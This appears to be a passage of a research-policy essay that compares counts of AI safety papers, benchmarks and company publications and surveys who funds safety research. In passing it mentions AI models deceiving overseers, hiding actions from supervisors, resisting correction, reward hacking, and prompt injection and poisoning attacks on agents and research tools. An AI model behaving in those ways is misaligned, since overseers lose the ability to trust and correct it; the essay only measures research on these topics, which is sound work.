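Timing explains some of the difference between the two counts, because the three-conference count includes 999 safety papers from 2026, a year that Silva and Oduro left out. If the 1,329 earlier papers covered the four topics at Silva and Oduro's rate of 1.3%, they would include 17 papers on those topics. The other 84 would have to come from 2026 and would be 8.4% of that year's safety papers. These topics are new and growing, but a jump from 1.3% to 8.4% would be very steep, so timing is probably not the whole explanation.

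The lists of topics also differ. Silva and Oduro's list has the same 17 safety topics as the other count plus two more: tests for harm and trustworthiness, with 91 papers, and auditing and third-party evaluation, with 13. A model placing a paper about testing for dangerous behaviour had one obvious choice on the shorter list and three on the longer one. If all 104 papers in the two extra topics counted as catastrophic, Silva and Oduro's share would be 132 out of 2,182, or 6.0%. That is certainly too high, because one of those topics includes tests for biased output, but it shows that the boundaries between a few topics can change the result by more than the whole gap between the counts.

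Red-teaming and adversarial robustness show the same effect. Their individual shares differ a lot between the two columns, but their combined share is 25% in both. The models probably used different criteria to separate attacking a system from defending it.

The two counts agree that most safety papers are about understanding, training and attacking models, and that few are directly about catastrophe. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two independent studies, because both used DeepSeek models to classify papers by title and abstract, with almost the same classes and topics. If DeepSeek models tend to misclassify a certain kind of paper, the error would appear in both counts. The papers they covered also overlap heavily, since 40,885 of Silva and Oduro's come from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The closeness of the 72% and 73% figures is partly a coincidence, because the first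 covers three topics and the second covers four. For the same three topics, the shares are 72% and 60%.

The counts also differ for earlier years. In the three-conference count, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022. Silva and Oduro found that more than half of the safety papers in 2020 were about understanding models, but that share is unstable because there were only 34 papers that year. They also classed robustness work on narrow vision models as reliability, which removed many of the older papers.

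Four topics are arguably too few to capture the work on catastrophic risk, since scalable oversight, monitoring, the theory of agents and "model organisms" (models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study them) are also partly about losing control of AI. Adding them raises the share to 9% in Silva and Oduro's count and 15% in the other. Adding every interpretability paper raises it to about 44% in both, since some researchers hope to use interpretability to catch a deceptive model. But much of that work is about how models represent facts or language, and it would be just as useful to someone with no interest in catastrophe. Work directly on catastrophic risk is probably rare at these conferences, while a much larger body of work might help with it.

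Both counts also miss the workshops, preprints, company reports and blog posts where AI safety researchers often publish. A company that tests whether its own model can help with weapons may have good reasons to keep the details private.

### Where toxicity and bias went

Neither list of topics has an entry for toxicity. Papers about it are scattered among red-teaming, alignment training, safeguards and ethics, so these counts can't show how many there are.

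Bias is easier to find because Silva and Oduro classify work on social bias in language models as ethics unless the paper treats it mainly as a safety problem of frontier models. They admit that this rule makes their finding that research on race is classed as ethics "partly true by construction". They respond that most frontier safety frameworks draw the same line, and that their other measures, such as the words used in abstracts to describe a harm, don't depend on the rule.

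The rule greatly affects the totals. The ethics class contains 690 papers on social bias and representational harm, such as stereotypes in generated text. If these were counted as safety research, they would make up 24% of its 2,872 papers, second only to interpretability, and the share of the four catastrophic topics would fall to 1.0%. If all 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination were counted, they would make up 45% of safety research. Depending on the rule, the same papers can therefore be used to argue that safety research ignores bias or that bias dominates it.

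Counts that define safety more broadly do put these topics near the top. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched titles and abstracts at machine learning and language conferences for keywords, and included toxicity, fairness, misinformation and factual errors in safety. By this definition, more than 2,000 papers in 2025 were about safety, roughly 12% of the total. One of the two largest areas was misinformation and factual errors, and the other was discrimination and hate speech. Malicious use and harmful content, such as violent or sexual material, had far fewer papers.

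That total is close to the combined 2,091 safety and ethics papers that Silva and Oduro found at similar conferences in the same year, but the two sets differ. Privacy is a large part of Silva and Oduro's ethics class but isn't one of Chalkidis and Søgaard's topics, and Silva and Oduro put truthfulness under reliability rather than safety or ethics.

Keyword searches also match irrelevant papers. One of Chalkidis and Søgaard's safety keywords is "risk", which in machine learning is also a technical term for a model's expected error. They narrowed some terms to avoid such mistakes but couldn't check thousands of papers by hand. They present the results as trends rather than exact numbers.

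Their most striking result is less sensitive to such errors. In 2025 they found that about ten out of 18,000 papers were on the effects of AI on thinking and mental health. None of the conference papers they searched were about deskilling, the loss of ability that can come from relying on AI, and two were about addiction. Some research on these problems is published elsewhere. They cite a medical journal study by Budzyń and colleagues of whether endoscopists lose skill after working with AI.

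### How definitions change the balance

Roytburg and Miller found almost as many safety papers as ethics papers, whereas Silva and Oduro, using similar material from a similar period, counted nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers. Roytburg and Miller selected papers with 216 keywords and then used a language model to filter the results. Their set has 2,874 purely safety papers, 2,959 purely ethics papers and 609 that mix the two.

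Silva and Oduro found 4,317 papers that both studies had classified, which allows a direct comparison of the definitions. They agreed with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels, but only 27% of their 1,882 safety labels. Silva and Oduro classified another 31% of those safety papers as reliability, because Roytburg and Miller's definition of safety includes robustness and uncertainty in ordinary models. They classified about a third as general machine learning, often because the papers used safety vocabulary in another sense, and the remaining 10% as ethics.

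Readers who prefer the broader definition can reasonably add the reliability papers back, because a tool that reads X-rays can hurt patients without any scheming if it fails on images from a new scanner. The narrow definition is useful for measuring how much research addresses the dangers that frontier companies say they worry about.

The oldest of these counts uses the broadest definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, trained a model to find anything related to AI safety or security in a very large collection of academic articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Yearly output more than quadrupled over that period, but safety articles were still only about 2% of AI research. ETO warns that its model produces false positives, and its data include only articles with English titles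 and abstracts.

Despite its broad definition of safety, the observatory finds a smaller share than the 4.2% in the three-conference count. This is partly because it compares safety with AI research of every kind, including applied work in other fields, whereas the conference count compares it with papers at the conferences where safety researchers are most active. The observatory's data also stop at 2023, just before the steepest growth. In Silva and Oduro's count, safety's share rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024.

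### What safety benchmarks test

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with a method of scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare models, so the topics benchmarks cover influence which failures developers try to fix.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, using a definition of safety that includes ethics, privacy and fairness. They found that 170 (81%) use predefined tests for risks that researchers already understand. These typically measure toxicity, bias or resistance to known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Another 33 look for new forms of known risks, such as new jailbreaks, and only two of the 210 found behaviour that nobody had predicted.

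The 81% includes tests of hacking ability and medical errors as well as toxicity and bias. Yu and colleagues don't give totals by topic, so the share about toxicity and bias alone is unclear. They also stopped adding benchmarks once new ones showed no new patterns, so the 210 are not a complete list. The review is stronger evidence about how benchmarks test models than about which topics they cover. In 68% of the benchmarks, a model gets a single question with no further conversation, which is unlike most real use.

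The number of benchmarks on a topic is also a poor measure of how often people encounter the problem. Yu and colleagues give the example of Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, which refused 95% of hateful or toxic requests in one benchmark and 81% of sexual ones. But in a public collection of chatbot conversations, sexual requests were about 42 times as common as hateful or toxic ones. Combining these figures gives an estimated rate of unwanted sexual output more than 150 times the rate for toxic output. Some toxicity benchmarks exist only to replace older ones that are no longer useful. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the increasingly frequent release of new ones partly to cultural change and to test questions leaking into training data.

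*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to compare 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the risks listed in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. More than 100,000 questions related to hallucination and about 56,000 to bias. Only 17 related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none tested whether a model could evade human oversight.

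The choice of benchmarks explains much of this. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge on which Prandi and colleagues count wrong answers as hallucinations. Another benchmark, BBQ, supplies 96% of the bias questions. The six benchmarks don't include SecureBio, a biosecurity test that OpenAI and Anthropic both use, although the study's own survey of developers' documents lists it. An exam question is also unlikely to show whether a model would hide its actions from the people supervising it. The finding that popular general tests don't cover catastrophic risks therefore doesn't mean that nobody tests for them.

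*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) collects 40 tests of AI agents, which are systems that can take actions such as running code or sending email. Two of the tests date from 2023, and the rest are later. Most put the agent in a simulated environment. The tests cover outside threats, such as a malicious user or instructions hidden in a web page, more than problems in the agent itself, such as resisting correction.

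The results also depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. When Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks, the safety rankings barely agreed, scoring 0.10 on a scale of agreement from 0 to 1. Having many tests therefore doesn't mean that researchers can reliably measure the risk.

### What companies publish

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 posts on Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. A language model classified each as safety research or not from its title alone. The safety share rose over time at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell steadily at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

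The author warns against comparing the companies too closely, because a blog post takes a different kind of effort from a research paper. Anthropic may also be doing as much safety research as before while its product teams publish more, so a drop in safety's share of its publications wouldn't necessarily mean it is doing less safety research.

The documents that companies publish with their models give some idea of which topics their safety research covers. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the documents of seven model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, from 2022 to 2025 for mentions of risks. Discrimination and hate speech appeared from the beginning, while cyberattacks and weapons received more attention in the last two years. The search counts any mention of a risk, so a sentence promising to address bias counts as much as a month of testing.

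AI companies contribute less to conference safety research than their public profile suggests. In the three-conference count, researchers from Google DeepMind appear on 107 safety papers, those from OpenAI on 74 and those from Anthropic on 51. Together, the three companies appear on at most about a tenth of the total. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, but in 2026 only 150 of 954 did. That count misses some links, but most of the growth has come from researchers outside the organisations that usually feature in arguments about AI safety.

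### A result that suits none of the four views

Neither catastrophic risk nor deployed systems dominate the published work, and this causes difficulties for everyone in the debate.

Silva and Oduro count more than 60 papers on fairness and discrimination for each one on the four catastrophic topics. Ethics research also kept roughly the same share of a fast-growing literature while safety research expanded, mostly through work on how models function and how to break or restrain them. These findings make it hard to argue that fear of extinction has taken over AI research, or that work on catastrophe has displaced research on present harm. The complaint about frontier safety frameworks still stands, because a framework can leave out discrimination however many papers cover it.

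People who prioritize catastrophic risks can cite the 28 papers as evidence that these risks are neglected in absolute terms. But they have to explain why safety research has grown rapidly yet produced so little on the dangers they consider most urgent. If the explanation is that the important work is published elsewhere, conference papers are poor evidence of neglect. The same explanation could apply to research on deployed tools, which also appears in medical and legal journals.

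Safety papers rarely use evidence from real use, as those who would start with deployed products point out. Strauss and colleagues' finding that a small share of company papers cover high-stakes uses is consistent with this. Research on catastrophe is too rare at these conferences to be crowding out studies of real use. Laboratory work on models competes with them more directly, and many researchers can do it with a benchmark and some computing power, without needing data such as hospital records.

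Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want AI safety and AI ethics researchers to work on shared problems, and one of their main examples is the difficulty of explaining what an AI system is doing. Interpretability, the largest safety topic, is close to that problem. But only 2% of the interpretability papers in Silva and Oduro's count mention any harm to people, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

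## How much research examines AI systems in use

The claim that researchers neglect AI products after release depends heavily on the count by Strauss and colleagues. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). By their definition, 1,178 of the papers are about safety and reliability. Their count covers a few influential institutions wherever they publish, so it is better for comparing companies with universities than a conference count, which includes anyone who gets a paper accepted.

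The figures below come from the 2025 working paper. Strauss and colleagues published a version in the journal IEEE Access in 2026 with the same two totals, institutions and end date. The clearest change is that they now describe the 1,178 papers as being about "risk and reliability". That label fits better because the definition includes ordinary performance testing as well as misalignment and misuse.

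### How the count works

The team found most of the papers by searching OpenAlex, an open database of research publications, for terms such as "language model" and "GPT". OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic, so the team added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They left out system cards, in which companies describe a new model's tests and limits.

To find the safety papers, the researchers first kept only those whose title or abstract contained at least one of about two dozen words, such as "privacy", "bias", "evaluation" or "control", which removed roughly half. An OpenAI model then checked the papers that were left and rejected most of them. A model also sorted the remaining papers into eight categories, including alignment, testing and evaluation, ethics and bias, and "post-deployment risks and model traits". The working paper reports no check of these labels by human readers.

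Allowing only one category per paper hides some relevant work. Several well-known papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree too readily with its users, were classified under alignment, although people encounter sycophancy in finished products. Strauss and colleagues therefore ran a separate keyword search for eight risk areas. This search, which covered all the generative AI papers rather than only the safety ones, produced their headline result.

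They also had to decide how to count papers with authors at several institutions. Counting such a paper once for each institution would inflate the totals, so they used fractional authorship:

institution's share of a paper = its authors on the paper / all authors on the paper

If a paper has ten authors, four at Google DeepMind, one at Stanford and five at a hospital outside the study, Google DeepMind gets credit for 0.4 of a paper and Stanford for 0.1. The other 0.5 is not counted. If the paper has 200 citations, Google DeepMind gets 80 and Stanford gets 20. This adjustment reduces the 9,439 papers to the equivalent of 5,105, of which 3,578 belong to the universities and 1,527 to the companies.

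The method treats the eleven institutions fairly, but it may undercount research on AI in use more than other research. A study of a tool in a hospital usually needs clinicians as authors, and if they work outside the eleven institutions, their share of the paper isn't counted. A benchmark paper by four people in a computer science department at one of the eleven counts in full.

### Eight risk areas

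The table gives the adjusted number of papers in each area. The last column appears to be the share of those papers that the model also labelled as safety and reliability research.

| Risk area | Examples of search terms | University papers | Company papers | Also labelled safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | hospital, clinician, health insurance | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | misinformation, spam, phishing | 53 | 8 | 38% |
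| Accuracy | hallucinations, coding errors | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Finance | finance, financial | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Disclosure | audits, model cards | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Behavioural | sycophancy, persuasion, addictive | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Commercial | marketing, advertisements, hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Copyright | copyright law, data attribution | 3 | 2 | 94% |

Strauss and colleagues give totals of 217 university papers and 67 company papers. The rows add up to 220 and 70, perhaps because a few papers match two areas. The totals are 6% of the universities' 3,578 generative AI papers and 4% of the companies' 1,527. The shares of citations are almost the same.

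The 4% is a share of all the company papers, not just the safety papers. *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), the AI Disclosures Project's summary for general readers, confuses the two when it says that 96% of corporate "safety" outputs stop at concerns that come before release. That 96% is 1,460 company papers, and more than 1,200 of them aren't about safety. Most of those are presumably about making models work better, so nobody would expect them to discuss how AI is used in places like hospitals.

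The last column of the table allows a rough estimate of the share of safety research that examines AI systems in use. Multiplying the number of company papers in each row by that row's percentage gives 2.3 medical papers, 13.2 on accuracy, and about 32 in total. The companies have 255 safety papers after adjustment, so their share is about 12%. The same calculation for the universities gives about 82 out of 438, or 19%. Both estimates assume that the percentages apply equally to companies and universities. The companies' share is still lower than the universities', but both are about three times the published shares.

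Neither version measures how much research examines AI in use, because the search terms describe subjects rather than methods. A laboratory test of whether a model invents figures when it summarises financial reports would count, although it involved no customers. So would a paper on reward hacking, which is one of the behavioural search terms and is often a problem during training. But "Clio: Privacy-preserving insights into real-world AI use", which describes Anthropic's system for analysing real conversations with Claude, has none of the terms in its title and would count only if one appeared in its abstract.

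In a footnote to the working paper, the team reports asking two language models what share of the testing and evaluation papers dealt substantively with systems after release, through user studies, live monitoring or data from real use. The estimates ranged from about 15% to 35%, with little apparent difference between companies and universities. Both models left many papers unclassified, so these figures are only rough.

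Those figures are far higher than Silva and Oduro's finding that 0.8% of safety papers used evidence from deployed systems. This is partly because the footnote covers only testing research, where studies of users are most likely to appear. Its criteria are also looser, since a paper can meet them by addressing problems after release, or by observing volunteers using a prototype, without using data from a product on the market. Published research on AI in use is a minority by either measure, but the evidence doesn't support a precise figure.

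### What the count could miss

The search terms are narrow. The search would miss a paper about whether doctors check AI-written patient notes unless the paper used "hospital", "clinician" or "health insurance". Searching for "finance" and "financial" would miss many papers on loans or credit scores. Copyright is the only legal topic with its own row, so a study of invented citations in court filings would count only if it used a word such as "hallucinations".

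These gaps would have to be very large to overturn the result. If the terms found only half of the relevant company papers, the true share would be about 9%. For the share to reach 25%, the terms would have to miss more than four out of five of those papers.

The choice of institutions is a more serious problem for judging research as a whole. OpenAlex is not limited to computer science, so a Stanford doctor's article in a medical journal could qualify. But the study leaves out papers from hospitals, professional bodies, regulators and universities outside the United States unless a co-author works at one of the eleven institutions. These are some of the most likely places to find research on AI tools in medicine and law. The study can show that leading AI companies publish little about those uses, but not that nobody studies them.

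The study also covers companies unevenly. The team didn't collect papers from Meta's website, and OpenAI's best-known paper on training a model to follow instructions appears in the data only as an earlier version with no citation count. That paper has about 13,000 citations, while all of OpenAI's other work in the study has 17,709 after adjustment. Including the paper would raise the company's total by nearly three quarters and strengthen the team's argument that companies dominate the field. Even without it, company papers average 78 citations and university papers 22, so the topics that companies choose probably influence other researchers more than their number of papers suggests.

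The working paper has some smaller inconsistencies. The text gives 57 university papers on medicine, but the table has 53. The text also says the usual ratio of university to company papers widens to "3 or 5 times" for misinformation and medicine, but the table's figures give nearly seven to one and six to one. The first version said that many high-risk areas were especially neglected in academic research, and a later version corrected "academic" to "corporate". In the tables of sample sizes, the row labelled "all generative AI" appears to contain only the papers outside safety, because adding the safety papers gives the published totals. None of this changes the main finding, and the correct ratios show a wider gap between companies and universities than the text does.

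The end date matters more because the data stop in March 2025, before much of the research on AI agents and before many professional tools came into wide use. Strauss and colleagues note that several institutions, Google DeepMind in particular, also published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, and that the company may be holding work back for competitive reasons.

Strauss and colleagues list misinformation and hallucination among the neglected areas, but Chalkidis and Søgaard place both in one of the largest areas in their count, and the largest at FAccT. The two results are compatible, because misinformation and accuracy are among the three largest rows in the table above and look neglected mainly in comparison with all generative AI research. Addiction is a better example of a gap, because neither count found more than two papers on it.

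### The software around the model

Much of what can go wrong in use happens outside the model. Suppose a bank builds a customer assistant on another company's model. A filter checks the customer's message, and a retrieval step finds relevant bank documents and adds them to the prompt. The model drafts an answer, a second filter checks it, and a log records the exchange so that staff can look for problems. If the retrieval step finds last year's fees, the customer gets a wrong answer even if the model summarises the document accurately. The bank's settings also affect the answers, and the model's developer may never see those settings.

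Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their data. Judging by the titles, two concern the review of advertisements on Google, one concerns moderation in open-source software projects, and one is about helping people judge whether online posts are toxic, so none covers filters on a chatbot's answers. But the data also seem to omit relevant work. Llama Guard, a model Meta researchers published in 2023 that screens both the messages people send to a chatbot and its replies, is not among the four.

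In a later count, *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) searched the titles of 28,560 papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR from 2023 to 2025. Of the papers they tagged as alignment research, they estimate that 58% to 64% were about changing a model through training, and 5% to 8% were about safeguards that operate while a system is running, such as permission checks, output filters and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can affect). Overall, they estimate that there were 8 to 12 papers on training for each paper on these safeguards, and they found more work on training at every conference in every year.

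The direction of that result is more reliable than its size. A title often doesn't show where a safeguard operates, and some of the web pages that Ng and colleagues used were cut short, so they had to correct for missing papers. Counts based on abstracts give a much smaller imbalance than the figure of 8 to 12. Papers on alignment training outnumbered those on safeguards by 2.3 to 1 in the count of the same three conferences from 2019 to 2026, and by 3.2 to 1 in the count by Silva and Oduro. The categories don't match exactly, since a "safeguard" may be something a model learns in training.

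Ng and colleagues also note that many of the best-known safeguards appear mainly in technical reports, product documentation and demonstrations. Conference counts therefore underestimate the engineering work. The underestimate may be smaller for independent testing, because a company's documentation usually describes how a safeguard works but not how often it fails.

Ng and colleagues examined the documentation of eleven AI agent products and one benchmark system. Eleven of the twelve record the output of the tools an agent uses, and nine record changes to files. But only two, the benchmark and GitHub's Copilot coding agent, document a rule that the agent must supply evidence, such as a passed software test, before the system accepts that a task is finished. The other products largely leave users to check whether the agent has done what it reports. Some may have checks that their makers haven't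 described publicly.

Checks of this kind also matter for simpler products. A support chatbot at Cursor, a maker of coding software, told customers that each account was limited to one device. No such limit existed, and the company had to refund users. A search of Cursor's policies would have revealed the error, regardless of which model wrote the reply.

Research on retrieval is growing, though much of it relies on simulations. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviews 34 works on attacks against AI systems that search the web and write up what they find. Nineteen used simulated or stored pages, and eleven used the live web. None of the 34 followed a complete poisoning attack on a commercial deep research product, from planting a false page to seeing its content in the finished report. Researchers have good reason to avoid that experiment, since a false page on the live web could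 mislead real people. But this leaves companies as the only ones who can easily run a full test, on private copies of their own products. The 34 works also use more than ten incompatible measures of success, which makes their results hard to compare.

Monitoring has a similar gap. Strauss and colleagues reported in April 2025 that Clio covered conversations in Anthropic's own consumer app but not business traffic that reaches Claude through other companies' software. It would therefore normally miss an AI scribe or bank assistant built on Claude. The companies that build these products might keep their own logs, but outside researchers would have to ask each company for access.

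### Smaller studies of use

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) examines individual deployments rather than counting papers. It covers 28 cases in education, healthcare, software engineering and law, and finds that good benchmark results had not translated into real usefulness. Mondal and Bhardwaj want researchers to follow users over time and measure whether they become better able to reach their goals. The cases can't show how often good benchmark results do lead to real usefulness, but they do show that published evidence about deployed tools exists for researchers to collect.

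Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks in universities and companies for *Between Rigor and Reality*. They found that the benchmarks were less useful for evaluating deployed systems than they were meant to be, partly because it is hard to get different raters to agree on what counts as unsafe. The developers also had no clear way to make results hold outside the test. Five interviews are too few to show how common these views are, though benchmark developers have little obvious reason to exaggerate the limits of their own work.

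Researchers know even less about what happens inside the companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research on how companies try to build AI responsibly, finds that practice around generative AI is still substantially under-studied. It recommends research inside the leading AI companies, where fast development may create problems that older technology firms don't have. It also recommends that researchers, who have documented the obstacles consistently for years, move on to building remedies and testing them in working organisations.

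## Who pays for safety research and what they pay for

Following users for years or testing a remedy inside a working hospital costs money, so researchers need a funder whose aims include such work. Most foundations that describe their work as AI safety started from a different concern. Campos and Schiff, in *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, trace this philanthropy to the early 2000s, when it emerged to deal with artificial general intelligence and existential risk.

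### One funder's share

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 of these funders. Its figures come from public information and a good deal of guesswork. Manifund, a platform through which donors support projects, is one of the 13. The table gives the figures as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
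| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | $64m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Six smaller funders | $22m | $118m |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m |

Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith wrote his report on power-seeking AI. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Longview advises wealthy donors on where to give. Until this year, SFF's grant rounds distributed only money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

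Coefficient gave $409 million of the $566 million that the listed funders gave in 2025, or 72%. The others gave $157 million combined. In 2026 Coefficient approved a single grant larger than that combined amount: $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will do alignment research.

Coefficient's 72% share depends on what counts as AI safety. Manifund's figure of $409 million combines two Coefficient funds, one for AI ($324 million) and one for global catastrophic risks ($85 million). Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2025, which would make the share 69%. The table also leaves out some donors. The Future of Life Institute gave $7 million in 2025, and Astralis gave more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If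 all of that belonged to 2025, including it would lower the 72% to 68%.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, one of the smaller funders, made $1.75 million of its grants through Manifund, so that money is probably counted in both rows. Removing the double counting changes Coefficient's 2025 share by only a fraction of a percentage point.

Coefficient's expected share for 2026 is lower, at 54%, but the 2026 figures are much less reliable than the 2025 ones. The August version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* put Longview's 2026 giving at $350 million and SFF's at $30 million; by November, those estimates were $200 million and $64 million. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is also an estimate, because the foundation hasn't published a list of its grants in this area. If it gives only the $130 million it was finalising in June, and Longview repeats the $75 million it directed to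 all causes in 2025, Coefficient's share would be 62%. Funding is also more concentrated when counted by donor instead of by fund, because Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round.

More donors may be coming. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, discusses a projection that new AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, for all causes. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that this depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares, which would tie the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies to those companies' value. As a precaution against a conflict of interest, Coefficient normally donates the shares it gets from investing in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation.

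Conference papers show much less dependence on one funder. In the three-conference count described earlier, 120 safety papers credit Open Philanthropy, 10 credit the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 credit the Future of Life Institute. Those 120 are about 5% of the roughly 2,300 papers whose full text was available. The true number may be higher because the search could miss a credit in an appendix, and a researcher on a fellowship may thank the fellowship without naming the foundation behind it. Even if it were three times as high, someone else would have paid for most of the papers, presumably universities, research councils and companies.

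### What the calls for proposals include

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations, with grants from $200,000 to more than $200 million. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Coefficient automatically filters out proposals "not directly related to catastrophic risks from AI" and any that its systems identify as AI-generated. Coefficient's *Build something important* lists ideas and invites others, provided they also reduce catastrophic risk. Its earlier call on AI governance, *Request for Proposals*, had the same focus and closed in January.

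This follows from the view that research should address catastrophic risks first, and Coefficient is open about it. But its case for new institutions would apply more widely. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* observes that aviation has incident investigators, medicine has trial regulators and finance has independent auditors, while AI had nothing similar until recently. An AI scribe works in medicine, yet the MHRA has decided that it isn't a medical device. An incident investigator for scribes would be the kind of institution that Coefficient admires, but it would address a risk that Coefficient's filter excludes.

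Other funders define their scope differently. Tallinn's priorities for SFF include liability laws and labelling requirements, which could affect ordinary products as well as frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation's programme covers biological and cyber defences, model safety and AI's effects on young people, but researchers can't apply to it. A German investor launched the GTR AI Safety Fund in September with €50 million over three to seven years. Its areas include AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour. Those effects might include deskilling or addiction, on which Chalkidis and Søgaard found almost no conference papers.

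Suppose a researcher wants to plant errors in AI scribes' drafts and count how many the doctors catch. Tailwind would probably reject the proposal without reading it. Schmidt Sciences funds academic work on trustworthy AI, but its three AI safety calls for 2026 have closed. She could post the project on Manifund, where anyone can ask for money and grants go up to $500,000, but it would compete for donors with projects on catastrophic risks. She would probably have a better chance if she presented it as health research and applied to other funders.

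### Money for present harms and deployed tools

The largest philanthropic pledge on AI's present effects is probably Humanity AI, which the MacArthur Foundation and nine other foundations announced in October 2025. They promised $500 million over five years. Spread evenly, that is $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

The coalition's pooled fund has started much smaller. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) describes $8 million in first awards and plans for a $10 million open call. Nine organisations received $500,000 each. They include the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, and the AI Now Institute, which was funded to work on AI's effects on labour, climate and government. Another $3 million went to a programme that brings communities together in libraries to discuss how AI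 should be used.

These grants support people Silva and Oduro would probably want funded, but little of the money is for testing products. The grant closest to a regulated workflow is to Student Defense, for guidance to colleges adopting AI. The open call or the foundations' separate budgets could still fund a study of error rates in loan decisions or medical notes.

More money is available for building such tools. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and others plan to spend $1 billion over 15 years on AI for public defenders, parole officers, social workers and similar staff. That averages about $67 million a year for software that will inform decisions about people's liberty and welfare. Some of it may pay for evaluation, but the stated purpose is to build the tools.

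The British government has come closest to funding research on regulated workflows under the name of AI safety. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announces 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for research on the systems into which AI is being introduced. Four of the projects appear from their titles to concern regulated work: one on overseeing language models in clinics, one on AI agents in judicial decisions, one on investment strategies and one on AI in the public sector. Together, these four could have received at most £800,000. Another project, at the University of Nottingham, is about how to investigate AI incidents and learn from them.

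The AI Security Institute also runs a larger programme on misalignment, the Alignment Project. In February 2026 the institute announced the project's first 60 awards and put total support at £27 million, including money from charities, companies and other governments. The project's call, the institute's *The Alignment Project*, accepts only applications on the risks from misaligned systems. A third programme, the Challenge Fund, has £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The institute's *Grants* mentions finance and healthcare as places where AI could cause systemic disruption, so a study of a deployed tool might qualify if it dealt with failure on that scale.

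Governments outside Britain also fund work on the longer-term risks. Canada and Germany are giving C$300 million to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). LawZero is building an AI system to monitor and restrain other AI systems. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million each for a year's work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance.

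These totals all exclude health agencies, hospital research budgets and most research council grants. They also exclude regulators' test programmes, such as the MHRA's AI Airlock, in which companies try out medical AI products under the regulator's supervision. A grant to study whether an AI tool misses cancers may appear in a public database under radiology, without being labelled as AI safety. Estimating this spending would require searching health, legal and financial research grants for the AI tools they examine.

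### A total of nearly $3 billion

Critics of AI safety philanthropy give much larger figures. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has spent years mapping the think tanks, nonprofits and futurists that warn about AI. Weiss-Blatt published a new tally, titled "Nearly $3 Billion", in October 2026.

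That sum is more than five times what the bulletin's 13 funders gave in 2025, so it must combine several years, include money that donors have only promised, or count donors outside the list. A total covering many years can easily be that large. Manifund's own database, Trace, lists more than 4,900 grants totaling $3.5 billion, some from as early as 2007.

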